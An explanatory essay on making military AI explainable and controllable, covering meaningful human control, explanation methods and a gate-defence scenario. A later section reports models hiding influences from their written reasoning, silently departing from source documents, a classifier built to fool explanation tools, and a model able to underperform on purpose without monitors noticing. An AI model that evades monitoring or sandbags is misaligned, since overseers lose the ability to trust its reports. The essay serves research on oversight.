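# Making Military AI Explainable, Specifying Its Values and Correcting Its Behaviour

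## Military AI decisions and the ways they go wrong

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search surveillance footage, rank possible targets, plan missions, schedule maintenance, sort the wounded by urgency and steer weapons. In most of these uses, a person must act before any force is used, but the software can still contribute to harm. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) notes that a program that only labels contacts as friendly or hostile can lead someone further down the chain of command to open fire.

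There are three broad ways to keep such systems in line with what people want. Engineers can have a system produce an account of why it gave an output (explanation). They can state values in a form that a machine can apply, such as rules or weights (value specification). Or people can judge what the system does and use those judgements to change its later behaviour (feedback). Each method addresses some failures but not others, so this section describes the failures first.

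### Decision support and autonomous weapons

A decision-support system identifies, ranks or recommends, and leaves the decision to a person. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Both have existed for decades. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces decision support back to the 1970s, when it ran on hand-built decision trees. The US Navy has deployed the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that protects ships from missiles and aircraft, since 1980. An operator normally controls it directly. When more threats arrive than a person can track, the operator switches on an automatic mode and the gun engages them by itself, as a former Pentagon official explains in War on the Rocks' *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025).

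The best-known recent example of decision support is Lavender, a database that the Israel Defense Forces use. Most public knowledge of it comes from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. According to Wood and colleagues, Lavender combines phone and messaging metadata, social-media connections and frequent changes of address into a risk score for each person, and flags the people with the highest scores for possible lethal action.

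The distinction matters because, as Wood and colleagues argue, a criticism of one kind of system often fails to apply to another. With a system like Lavender, much of the worry is about how a ranked list frames the officer's choice, and whether an officer who formally decides has in practice let the system choose who may die. With a missile that picks its target within narrow limits set before launch, nobody is reading a recommendation at that moment, and the worries are limited to whether the missile is reliable and predictable. A clearer explanation on a screen might help the officer, but nobody would be there to read it when the missile picks its target.

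Testing for one fault can also miss another in the same category. For example, testing whether face-recognition software makes more errors with some ethnic groups would not show whether a program that summarises intercepted speech flags harmless local idioms as suspicious.

The two categories are less distinct than their definitions suggest, because some weapons can move between them. An operator can switch the Phalanx from one to the other, and Ukrainian firms sell "last mile" modules that take over a drone's targeting when jamming cuts the link to its pilot. It is more useful to ask what such a weapon is doing at a given moment, and who could still change that, than which category it belongs to.

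Military AI systems also differ in how they get their behaviour. In a hand-written program, engineers spell out the instructions. Such systems usually behave deterministically, and van Diggelen and colleagues give guided torpedoes and planning software as examples. In a system that learns from data, developers supply many examples, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit them. People control such a system largely through the examples they choose. Engineers can normally trace a bad output to a line of a hand-written program, but they can't do this with a learned model, so explaining learned models is a research problem in its own right. Many products combine the two approaches. Palantir, a US software company, describes its MetaConstellation platform as running learned models over satellite and radar data and then sending alerts according to rules that users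 write.

### A gun at the gate

*A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles* (Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues, 2024) describes an invented scenario in which terrorists have been attacking an urban operating base for several months. They fill cars with explosives, disguise them as civilian traffic and accelerate as they near the entry gate, which is close to buildings and staff. Even when the guards recognise an attack, they have very little time to respond, and many people have died.

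The base commander therefore authorises RivalReveal, a set of remotely activated, rapid-fire guns that can stop a light vehicle. The guns work at several levels of autonomy. A guard can command them to fire at a vehicle identified as hostile, or can give orders beforehand, after which they fire automatically inside a predefined target zone. The same gun can therefore count as decision support or as an autonomous weapon, depending on how it is used. Because space is tight, the commander cannot keep base personnel out of the zone altogether. The main hazard is harm to bystanders, but the guard may also mistake a harmless vehicle for a hostile one, or a hostile vehicle for a harmless one.

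International humanitarian law, the law on conduct in war, places three duties on whoever uses these guns. *Distinction* means directing attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians. *Proportionality* means not attacking even a lawful target when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. *Precaution* means taking whatever steps are feasible to spare civilians, such as checking the target, choosing weapons and timing to limit harm to them, giving warning where circumstances allow, and calling off an attack that turns out to be a mistake. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out all three duties for wars between states. The gate scenario is an internal conflict, but the International Committee of the Red Cross regards the same duties as customary law there too.

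A driver on a suicide attack at the gate is a lawful target, but the family in the next car is not. Proportionality depends on who is near the line of fire and what the bomb would do if it reached the buildings. Precaution depends mostly on how the commander placed barriers and warning signs, tested the guns and shaped the zone in earlier weeks, because there is almost no time for it in the last few seconds.

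These duties help more in ruling out actions than in choosing among those that remain. Van Diggelen and colleagues retell a case from a US colonel who fought in Afghanistan. Taliban fighters are shooting from the roof of a small apartment building, and nobody knows whether families are inside. The soldiers can destroy the building, approach and aim at the gunmen directly, or withdraw and give up the position. Each option divides the risk differently between soldiers and civilians, and distinction and proportionality offer little guidance on which to choose.

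### Meaningful human control

Much of the debate about autonomous weapons centres on "meaningful human control", the requirement that people, rather than computers, stay in control of what a military system does and answerable for it. Many states and campaigners endorse this requirement, but its meaning remains in dispute. Heijnen and colleagues report that two Dutch government advisory councils found no agreed international definition, beyond the point that human judgement should always be preserved. NATO's published principles for responsible military AI do not settle how to build such control either. According to War on the Rocks, the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons instead calls for "appropriate levels" of human judgement over the use of force and does not require a human in the loop. On that reading, a commander who authorises an attack and an operator who launches the missile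 have supplied the judgement, even if nobody can recall the missile afterwards.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the fullest philosophical account of meaningful human control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They note that having a human present is not enough, since someone who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on controls very little. The guard at the gate could easily become that person. They then draw on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for an action when the mechanism that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. They extend "mechanism" to include machines as well as minds, and arrive at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

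The first condition is tracking. The system has to respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it. They take the counterfactual test for this from the philosopher Robert Nozick. The system would register children at the target if, and only if, they were there, and its behaviour would change if people's reasons for attacking changed. A good record does not establish that a system meets this condition. Their example is an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. Similarly, a gate gun that had stopped every car bomb so far would still fail the condition if it would also have fired on a frightened father who accelerated to get his children away from a shooting.

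The other condition is that what the system did can be traced back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, requires that this person understand what the system can do and appreciate their own moral responsibility for its behaviour. The decision they answer for may come well before the harm. A drunk driver may be incapable at the time of the crash and still answer for having chosen to drink. Likewise, a guard with no chance to intervene may bear no blame, while the commander who approved automatic fire without asking about its failures does. Naming somebody as responsible achieves nothing unless that person has the training and the technical means to act. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) relaxes the condition so that an institution can satisfy it in place of a person. That seems too convenient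 for an army, because a ministry can hold full documentation on a gun that nobody on duty understands.

The account has two limits that matter to anyone building a system to satisfy it. First, it leaves open whose reasons count, so a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad ends, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept. Second, reasons sometimes don't determine which option to choose. Kozlovski describes choices in which neither option is better but the two are not equally good, such as the choice between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. The soldiers facing the apartment building may well have such a choice. An instruction to respond to the relevant reasons does not help them, or an engineer who has to turn those reasons into code.

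### Where a fault can enter

If the gun at the gate kills someone it should not have, or lets a bomb through, the fault may lie in what the system perceived, the goal people gave it, the guard's judgement, or a change around the base that nobody had allowed for.

Perception is the obvious place to look for the error. Heijnen and colleagues mention engineers composing image sets of representative "hostile vehicles", which is a strange task at this gate because the attackers choose cars that look like everyone else's. The load in the boot and the driver's intention make a car hostile, and a camera records neither. A learned classifier has to rely on proxies such as acceleration or a low rear axle, but a van full of floor tiles also sits low at the rear.

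Large training sets do not remove the problem. The algorithm in the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile, was trained on more than 800,000 frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that this would make less than ten hours of film and doubt that it is enough. The conversion is a little unfair, because well-chosen stills vary far more than consecutive frames do, but the number of frames alone is not evidence of reliability.

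Explanation is useful here if it reveals the stand-in. It is likely to help engineers before installation, or investigators afterwards, more than it helps a guard with seconds to act. Feedback can correct the classifier if someone establishes what each vehicle really was and there are enough cases to learn from. Value specification helps much less, because a rule against shooting civilians does not protect a civilian whose car the software has already labelled hostile. It can still set how certain the classifier must be before the gun fires, which is a moral choice between two kinds of error.

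Now suppose the perception is perfect and the instruction is to stop any vehicle that enters the zone above a set speed. An ambulance does so, and the gun fires and kills the crew, although nothing has malfunctioned. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which a system follows its immediate instructions perfectly but fails the wider purpose behind them. Killing the crew does not serve the wider purposes at the base, which include preventing further escalation and supporting the rule of law.

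Value specification is meant to fix this fault by writing in the exceptions and giving weight to the people nearby. This is hard to do well, partly because people often judge right and wrong by feeling and struggle to put their values into words, as Heijnen and colleagues observe. Explanation can help indirectly. "Vehicle above the speed limit inside the zone" accurately explains the shot, and it exposes the bad rule to anyone prepared to question that rule. Feedback could correct the rule or make it worse. If reviewers score the gun by the number of vehicles it stops, each round of correction will entrench the mistake.

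The guard can also make mistakes. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, can lead a guard to approve a false alarm, and a guard who has seen too many false alarms can let a bomb through. Some apparent errors of judgement are caused by bad design. Van Diggelen and colleagues warn of arrangements in which a human takes the blame for a decision that the system never gave them the time or information to make.

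It can also be hard to hold people responsible for a decision when they have no access to the machine's reasons. Kozlovski discusses a hiring manager who rejects an applicant on the advice of an accredited program, without knowing that the program is biased against Black women. He cannot give the real reason for the rejection, and it is hard to blame him directly for the discrimination. A guard who fires because a box on the screen turned red is in much the same position.

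Explanation is meant to correct this fault by giving the guard grounds to agree or refuse. Whether it does is an empirical question, and Santoni de Sio has since argued that explainable algorithms are neither necessary nor sufficient for closing gaps in responsibility. Feedback applies to people too, through training and incident reviews. Value specification can at most limit what the guard can order, for instance by blocking fire while someone is on foot in the zone.

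Requiring more human approvals is an appealing alternative, but it adds to people's workload. When van Diggelen and colleagues put eight soldiers through a simulated mission with robots in a virtual-reality laboratory, several valued control over the robots but did not want it if it meant more work. Such a small laboratory study is weak evidence, but the soldiers' concern is plausible.

Finally, everything may be right at installation, but conditions can change afterwards. Attackers may notice that the gun reacts to acceleration and start to arrive slowly, or a market may open beside the gate and fill the zone with pedestrians. Heijnen and colleagues list an enemy who anticipates the machine's predictable behaviour among the risks of military AI, and add that the values people bring to an operation can also shift. Explanation may give an early sign of change if the reasons behind the gun's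 outputs stop making sense to the people reading them, and it can inform a decision to leave the system switched off. Someone will have to restate the values for the new conditions. But discovering that conditions have changed requires feedback, because only feedback starts from what happened after the gun went into use.

Feedback is often slow, however. Heijnen and colleagues list fifteen methods of control, from legal restrictions to the selection of training data. Eleven take more than a day to affect what the system does, and only two work within ten seconds. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe a trade-off between prior control, which people exercise before the moral problem arises, and real-time control, which they exercise as it happens. The commander who draws the target zone on Monday has time to think but can only guess at Thursday's traffic, while the guard who sees that traffic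 on Thursday has only a few seconds.

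## How a system's output can be explained

An explanation can be a line of text on a gate guard's screen, a coloured overlay on a photograph, or a list of the rules that a program applied. Engineers can produce one for almost any system. Knowing whether the explanation is true is harder, because it can be clear and sensible but have little to do with what the software computed. Faithfulness is how far an explanation reflects what produced the output.

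Military users also need explanations that are stable and hard to manipulate. A slight shake of the camera should not change the reason given for the same alarm, and an enemy should not be able to arrange the scene, or tamper with the software, so that a wrong output comes with a convincing reason.

### Models that people can read

The simplest approach is to build a system whose workings a person can follow. Most early AI programs were of this kind. They used explicit rules to draw conclusions from facts, and a record of the steps served as the explanation. Rowe (2022), in *The comparative ethics of artificial-intelligence methods for military applications*, gives the example of a program that concludes a vehicle is hostile if it carries an adversary's markings and is in an area the adversary controls. The program gives the rule along with its conclusion. A decision tree similarly reaches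 a conclusion through a series of yes-or-no questions.

Such a trace is faithful by construction because it shows the rules the system ran, though it covers only the reasoning. If a camera system misidentified a delivery firm's logo as a military marking, the trace would accurately show how the system reasoned from that error, but the vehicle would still be harmless. Rowe also warns that long chains of if-then rules cause much the same trouble as the arithmetic inside a neural network.

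Learned models replaced many of these programs because they performed better, but the models left no readable trace. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched a four-year Explainable AI programme in May 2017 to address this. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) defines explainable systems as ones that can explain their rationale to a user, describe their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future. The intended users included intelligence analysts deciding which of a program's recommendations to pursue and operators sending autonomous vehicles along a route.

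Eleven teams developed the techniques. DARPA foresaw that they might modify deep neural networks to learn more explainable features, train models with a more readable structure from the start, or leave a model unchanged and infer a simpler approximation by experimenting on it from outside. The programme assumed that the most accurate methods tend to be the least explainable. Gunning and Aha illustrate this trade-off with a graph that they call notional, so it shows what the field expected rather than measurements.

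DARPA also held that only experiments on users could establish whether an explanation was effective. Such experiments are a sensible test of usefulness, but people can be satisfied with a false explanation, so explanations also need to be checked against the model.

### Dividing a score among its inputs

Feature attribution assigns each input a share of the model's output without changing the model. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper by the German defence firm HENSOLDT and the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, describes an assistant for guarding a military camp that might use this method. An airborne sensor watches several square kilometres. The software detects moving objects, joins the detections into trajectories, compares these with normal movement and highlights the unusual ones in colour on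 a grey map. In the scenario, it highlights a fast vehicle to the south and a group of people approaching from the east. Bars beside the map show how much speed, direction and the number of objects contributed to each threat assessment.

The officer then points two cameras at the events. The people turn out to be children playing, and the vehicle is a truck that is carrying armed men and has just turned towards the camp. A rule engine recommends asking the local police to escort the children away, and stronger measures against the truck. The officer can follow the advice, wait, or act before any advice appears. The officer must click to confirm each update, and the software logs the click, which later investigators can use, although a click is weak evidence that the officer understood the update.

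For the bars, HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB propose a tool named SHAP. It borrows a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. The inputs are the players and the model's score is the payoff. The share of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs, and $S$ is any group of them that leaves out $i$. The term $v(S)$ is the model's average score when the inputs in $S$ keep their actual values and the others vary as they do in a reference set of ordinary cases. The bracket is the change in score from adding input $i$ to the group. The fraction weights the groups so that the result is the average change over all possible orders of adding the inputs.

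In an invented example, a system scores a truck's threat from two inputs, speed and heading. The average score for ordinary traffic is 0.10. Setting only speed to the truck's value raises the average to 0.30, setting only heading raises it to 0.20, and setting both gives the truck's score, 0.80. Speed adds 0.20 if it is set first and 0.60 if it is set after heading, so its share is the average of the two, 0.40. Heading adds 0.10 if it is set first and 0.50 if it is set after speed, so its share is 0.30. The shares sum to 0.70, the gap between the truck's score and the average for ordinary traffic.

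The arithmetic is right, but most of this truck's score comes from the combination of speed and heading, which a bar chart can't show. Rowe notes that in neural networks generally, the correlations between factors often matter more than the individual factors.

Another model might give 0.50 for speed alone, 0.40 for heading alone and the same 0.80 for both. The shares would still be 0.40 and 0.30, so the officer would see identical bars. But this model gives vehicles at that speed an average score of 0.50 across all headings, so it would raise many more alarms about people who are merely in a hurry.

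The shares also depend on the reference set. The truck's speed would get a smaller share when compared with motorway traffic than with village traffic. Because the method mixes values from different cases, it can score impossible objects, such as a parked truck moving at 80 kilometres an hour. Twenty inputs form more than a million groups, so practical tools usually estimate the shares instead of calculating every term.

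### Heatmaps and the whaling ship

For images, the usual explanation is a saliency map, or heatmap, which colours the regions that mattered most to the output. Some methods work backwards through the network to calculate how sensitive the output score is to each region. Another method, RISE, works without access to the network's interior. It repeatedly covers random parts of the picture and records the new score. The map then shows a region as bright if the score tends to be higher when that region is visible.

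HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB demonstrate RISE on a scenario in which a submarine officer surveys nearby ships. They gave a photograph of a whaling ship to a classifier trained on the 20 best-represented classes in a database of naval ships. The classifier gave 28% to "training ship", which they treat as civilian, and 20% to "patrol boat", which is military. The heatmap for the military label was bright over the harpoon at the bow, and the one for the civilian label over the rigging. In the scenario, a warning prompts the officer to open the heatmaps, zoom in and recognise a harpoon for hunting whales. The officer concludes that the ship is a fishing boat and orders a dive to avoid a collision.

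This is a good illustration of what a heatmap can do, but it is not a trial, because the screens are mock-ups and the team chose the photograph for the purpose. The heatmap only marked a place in the picture, so the officer had to recognise what was there. Someone who had never seen a whaling harpoon could have mistaken it for a deck gun and become more confident in the military label. The classifier's two leading labels were also both wrong.

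Heatmaps can also be unfaithful, and this is easy to miss. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers and redrew the maps. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change completely, but the maps from some popular methods barely changed. Those methods were largely tracing the edges of objects, and their maps look convincing because people also look at objects.

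### Simpler stand-ins and smallest changes

A surrogate model is a simple model that imitates a complicated one. To explain one alarm, an engineer generates many slightly altered versions of the case and runs each through the original model. The engineer then fits a short formula or small decision tree to the results, giving most weight to the versions closest to the real case, and this formula or tree serves as the explanation. The engineer can measure its faithfulness as the share of new altered versions on which the two models agree.

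A surrogate that agrees with the system 95% of the time may still be wrong about the case at hand, so the engineer has to check that case too. Rowe suggests explaining a complex military plan with a simpler probability model that can account for a similar plan. This could help a staff officer understand the general considerations, but an explanation of a similar plan may omit whatever made the actual plan different.

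Counterfactual explanations instead describe how the input would have had to differ to change the output. The software searches for the smallest such difference. For the gate gun, it might find that the classifier would not have flagged the car at 38 kilometres an hour. Anyone can check this by running the altered case, so the explanation is faithful to the classifier's behaviour in that case. But there are usually several counterfactuals for the same output. The classifier might also not have flagged the car if its rear axle had been higher, and a screen that shows only the speed would hide the classifier's reliance on the axle. The designer also has to decide what counts as a small change, since the mathematics does not determine how ten kilometres an hour compares with five centimetres of axle height.

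### Confidence figures and Athena AI

An operator can use a system's confidence figure to decide when to look for the reasons behind an output, though the figure does not supply those reasons. Confidence figures are calibrated if they match how often the system is right, so 90% of the vehicles it labels hostile with 90% confidence should be hostile. Engineers check this by grouping past outputs by confidence and counting the correct ones in each group. If only 70 of 100 alerts at 90% confidence were correct, the system is overconfident, and engineers can rescale its scores until they match its accuracy on test data.

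Calibration alone does not make a system useful, however. If 2% of vehicles at the gate are hostile, a system that assigns every vehicle a 2% risk is perfectly calibrated but does not help distinguish hostile vehicles from the rest. Calibration also lasts only as long as conditions resemble the test data. The whaling ship's two low scores were a helpful warning, but a classifier can just as easily give a high score to a kind of ship that was absent from its training data.

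Athena AI, an Australian decision-support system, shows confidence figures to people who choose targets. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) describes an object classifier that looks for non-combatants, protected symbols, and signs of surrender or injury, and alerts the operator when a person or object cannot be targeted. In its example, a vehicle moves through a built-up area, where the people and buildings at risk change from moment to moment. The operator sees the classifier's confidence, the probability of blast damage and the frontal area of people (the surface they present). A 70-page legal and ethical framework guides the design, and the team reviews it every six months.

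These figures show the user only part of the decision logic, although Roberson and colleagues state that all of it is visible. From a confidence of 85% that someone is surrendering, the user cannot tell whether the classifier responded to raised hands or to a pale shirt. The blast figure is useful for weighing harm, but it can account only for people who have been detected.

A false alert spares a person who was a lawful target, but if the system misses a white flag, it shows no warning, and an operator may take that as clearance to attack. Roberson and colleagues call for training in when to cross-check the system and how to read its confidence ratings. One of them developed the system, and they give no figures for its accuracy or calibration.

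### Small changes and hostile ones

Small changes in the input can disrupt most of these explanations. Amirata Ghorbani, Abubakar Abid and James Zou showed in 2019 that imperceptible changes to an image could move the highlighted region without changing the classification. Two nearly identical cars can get different counterfactuals, one about speed and the other about the axle. A confidence score can change sharply when a car's appearance barely changes. Methods that rely on random sampling, such as RISE and most surrogates, can also give different results each time they run on the same image, and running them several times shows how much the results vary.

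A more stable explanation is not always better, though. If the classifier switches from one cue to another when the light changes, a faithful explanation has to switch too. Similarly, a readable rule with a threshold at 50 kilometres an hour gives different results at 49 and 51, but anyone who reads the rule can see where the result changes.

Enemies can mislead the system in two ways. The easier is to change what its sensors see. An attacker who learned that rigging raises the civilian score could put rigging on a patrol boat. The heatmap would then correctly highlight the rigging, and the officer would have a sensible-looking reason to accept the wrong label. Readable rules and counterfactuals would be particularly useful to such an attacker if they leaked, because they show how to evade the system. Counterfactuals are found by searching for the smallest change that alters an output. Attackers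 use the same search to fool image classifiers, and the change it finds is often a faint pattern of noise. They can also use it to raise the confidence of a wrong label.

The other way is through the software. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built a classifier that judged real people by their race but switched to a harmless rule when given the artificial variants that attribution and surrogate tools generate. The tools therefore reported harmless reasons. An army that buys a model from a long chain of suppliers should take seriously the possibility that the model hides its reasons in this way.

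Explanations can reveal secrets, such as data from classified equipment. Rowe proposes showing unclassified precedents with the same conclusion instead. This protects the source, but it shows the officer only similar past cases, not what produced the output.

### Language models that write out their reasoning

HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB also imagine an assistant that answers in ordinary language. In their example, an enemy armoured vehicle stops near a school, the operator asks whether it is now an eligible target, and the assistant says no, because of the school. They suggest building this with a large language model that retrieves the relevant orders before it answers. The answer includes a reason in plain English, and many current models also write pages of intermediate reasoning, known as a chain of thought. The reason and the chain of thought may not be faithful to how the model reached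 its answer, even though they look like the explanation that the earlier methods struggle to provide.

One test is to plant an influence and see whether the reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gave 12 models 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without hints such as a suggested answer. When the hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Earlier work that Young cites found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

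The gap between the reasoning and the final answer is more worrying for an operator who sees only the answer. In a keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers did. All these percentages are uncertain, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

Reading a model's reasoning closely is not enough to tell which parts of it mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured the importance of each step by stopping a model there and letting it finish the problem 50 times. They defined a step's importance as how much it changed the probability of reaching the original answer. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. A general remark about checking the problem setup did not change the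 probability, but a remark about the coordinates of one point raised it from about 52% to 94%. Other language models that read the reasoning identified the important steps better than a simple baseline did, but fell well short of what was possible.

A model's answer sometimes depends on very little of its written reasoning. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that general-purpose models needed fewer than 18% of their written steps on tests of sentiment and arithmetic, while OpenAI's o4-mini needed 74% to 88% on five of six tasks. The text isn't necessarily deceptive when few steps matter, since Du and colleagues found fewer important steps on easy problems, where the model is likely to get the answer anyway. Their evidence comes mainly from small models doing mathematics, so it may not apply to a large model interpreting orders.

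*Position* (2026) describes the most practical check for the vehicle by the school, which is to change the factor presented as decisive in the reasoning and see whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. An engineer would delete the school from the report and ask the assistant again. If it still answered no, and nothing else in the orders protected the vehicle, the school was not the whole reason. If it answered yes, the school did matter, though other unstated factors might matter too.

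Candid reasoning can also mislead a reader. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examines models that depart from a source document when they should report what it states. In 65.1% of Claude's reasoning texts on opposing sources, the model argued that the source was misinformation and then overrode it. GPT-4o more often departed from the source without saying so. Claude's reasoning is arguably the more faithful account of what produced the output. But a supervisor who had not seen the instruction to report what the source stated would find reasoning that looked responsible and no sign of disobedience. A staff officer who asked for a summary of an intercepted message would have the same problem.

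### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Developers use a model's written reasoning to catch misbehaviour as well as to explain its answers, but this has become less dependable. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, its most capable widely released model, was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better able to control its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it.

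OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which a second model answers a question about what Astra did during a task, such as whether a planted hint influenced Astra's answer. The second model sees only Astra's reasoning, only its actions, or everything. OpenAI then compares the second model's answers with the known facts.

Most of the decline came from Astra writing less. Its reasoning was shorter, sometimes empty, and often lacked the evidence the monitor needed. On several tests, the gap mostly closed when OpenAI compared reasoning of equal length. On two it did not, because the reasoning made the answer look independently justified when the planted influence had shifted it. All of this could have happened without Astra hiding anything. In separate tests where OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform without the monitors noticing,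 but OpenAI found no sign that it could conceal complex reasoning inside unrelated text.

OpenAI also reports that Astra respects security and safety restrictions more often than its predecessor, and it released the model partly on that basis. Better behaviour in tests does not restore the lost visibility, and the cause of that loss is unclear. Fortune (2026) reports that outside experts were alarmed by Astra's looped design, which passes data through the same layers repeatedly and so allows more computation between written words. They mainly feared that other companies would take the technique further. OpenAI is quite confident that the design did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning.

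The alternative is to examine a network's activations instead of its text. Activations are the numbers the network computes on the way from input to output. An engineer collects examples with and without some concept, such as "civilian present", records the activations for each and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart. The probe then estimates the likelihood that the activations from a new case represent the concept.

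A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network used it. To test whether it did, the engineer has to alter the activations or the input and see whether the output changes. Charles River Analytics, one of the DARPA teams, looked for a network's representation of concepts that users had defined, then systematically included or removed those concepts and built a causal model from the effects.

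Probes have the same kinds of weaknesses as the other methods. A probe can respond to something that merely accompanies the concept, become unreliable after a modest change of setting, or miss inputs that an attacker has crafted to evade it. It also requires access to the model's internals, which a ministry that rents a model over a network may not have. OpenAI lists activation monitoring among the alternatives it is still investigating.

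### One accurate account and a reliable system

Suppose an explanation passes every test so far. The gate gun's classifier flags a car that does contain a bomb, the screen shows the low rear axle as the reason, and an engineer confirms that this produced the output. The classifier will still flag the van full of floor tiles for the same reason, with an equally accurate explanation.

Faithfulness concerns the link between an output and the model, while reliability concerns how often outputs are right across the conditions the system will operate in. *AI Enabling Technologies* (Gadepally, Goodwin et al., 2019) accordingly lists explaining outcomes, measuring effectiveness, verification, and security against attack as separate parts of making AI robust.

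Explanations are much better at exposing faults than at ruling them out. One heatmap that highlights the snow behind a wolf is enough to show that something is wrong with a classifier, but even a hundred that highlight the wolf do not show that the next one will. Readable models are a partial exception because a person can inspect all the rules, not only those that produced a particular output, but someone still has to test the sensors that supply the facts.

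Little can substitute for testing a learned model on cases it has not seen and counting its errors, and this takes more cases than people tend to expect. A system that handles 300 independent test vehicles without a mistake could still have an error rate close to 1%, since a system with a 1% error rate would pass that test about 5% of the time. Roberson and colleagues report that Athena AI's developers keep a record of how each network performed on unseen footage. This is the right sort of evidence, although it counts for less once an enemy starts behaving differently from the people in the footage.

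## Whether explanations improve operators' decisions

An accurate explanation helps a gate guard or a targeting officer only if it leads to better decisions. To test this, researchers have to compare the decisions of people given advice and an explanation with those of people given the same task and advice but no explanation. There are fewer of these experiments than the size of the field would suggest. Their results conflict, partly because researchers measure different outcomes and report all of them as evidence that explanations work.

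### Understanding, trust, reliance and accuracy

Understanding is how well a person knows what the system does, and a good test is whether they can predict its behaviour. Trust is the belief that the system will do its job, which researchers usually measure by asking for a rating. Reliance is how often the person acts on the system's advice. Joint accuracy is how often the person and the system together reach the right answer. Gunning and Aha report that DARPA's teams assessed understanding, trust and task performance separately, which was sensible because an explanation can improve one and leave another unchanged or worse.

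*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) measured understanding in 48 people who worked alongside a simulated robot. Explanations helped them understand the situation, and a decision tree of the robot's rules also helped them predict what it would do next. In a second experiment, explanations helped novices but made experts perform worse, apparently because reading them took attention away from the task.

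People are also poor judges of whether an explanation has helped them. In *State2Explanation* (2023), 118 online workers learned a spacecraft-landing game from an expert player, and different groups received different explanations. People in every group tended to believe they had improved, although measured performance differed significantly between groups.

Someone can trust a system highly and still not rely on it. Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026), in *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, asked 56 people, mostly computer-science students, to answer seven questions about short videos. After seeing an AI's answer to each question, participants rated their trust and chose how they would use the AI on a similar task. They gave the highest trust rating 64 times, but in 37 of those cases they wanted to check the AI's work. These were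 stated intentions, and people in a hurry may check less than they intend to. Behaviour can also change while trust stays the same. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), a study of AI-assisted diagnosis, the high-stakes group took longer to decide than the low-stakes group but reported similar trust.

Explanations can raise trust and make decisions worse, as a hypothetical case illustrates. An officer judges 100 vehicles, each either hostile or harmless, using a system that is right about 80 of them. Rejecting the system's answer means giving the opposite one.

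| | Advice alone | Advice with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Officer's trust rating, out of 5 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Correct advice accepted, out of 80 | 72 | 76 |
| Wrong advice accepted, out of 20 | 8 | 16 |
| Right decisions, out of 100 | 84 | 80 |

With advice alone, the officer makes 16 mistakes, rejecting 8 correct answers and accepting 8 wrong ones. With explanations, the officer rejects only 4 correct answers but accepts 16 wrong ones, making 20 mistakes. The officer now trusts and relies on the system more, but does no better than the system would alone.

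More generally, let $p$ be the share of advice that is correct, $a$ the share of correct advice that the officer accepts, and $b$ the share of wrong advice that the officer accepts. Joint accuracy is then

$$pa+(1-p)(1-b)$$

An explanation therefore improves accuracy only if $p$ times the rise in $a$ is greater than $(1-p)$ times the rise in $b$. In this example, acceptance of correct advice rose by only 5 percentage points, but it needed to rise by 10 to offset the 40-point rise in acceptance of wrong advice.

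This calculation treats every mistake as equally bad, which would be strange at the gate. It also needs a right answer to score decisions against. Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that researchers have applied the idea of matching trust to a system's reliability well beyond problems that have such an answer. Whether an aircraft is friendly is a question of fact, but the decision to destroy the apartment building, approach it or withdraw also depends on what the soldiers are trying to achieve and which options they have thought of. Their choice could still be badly framed even if a system predicted the blast perfectly.

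### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

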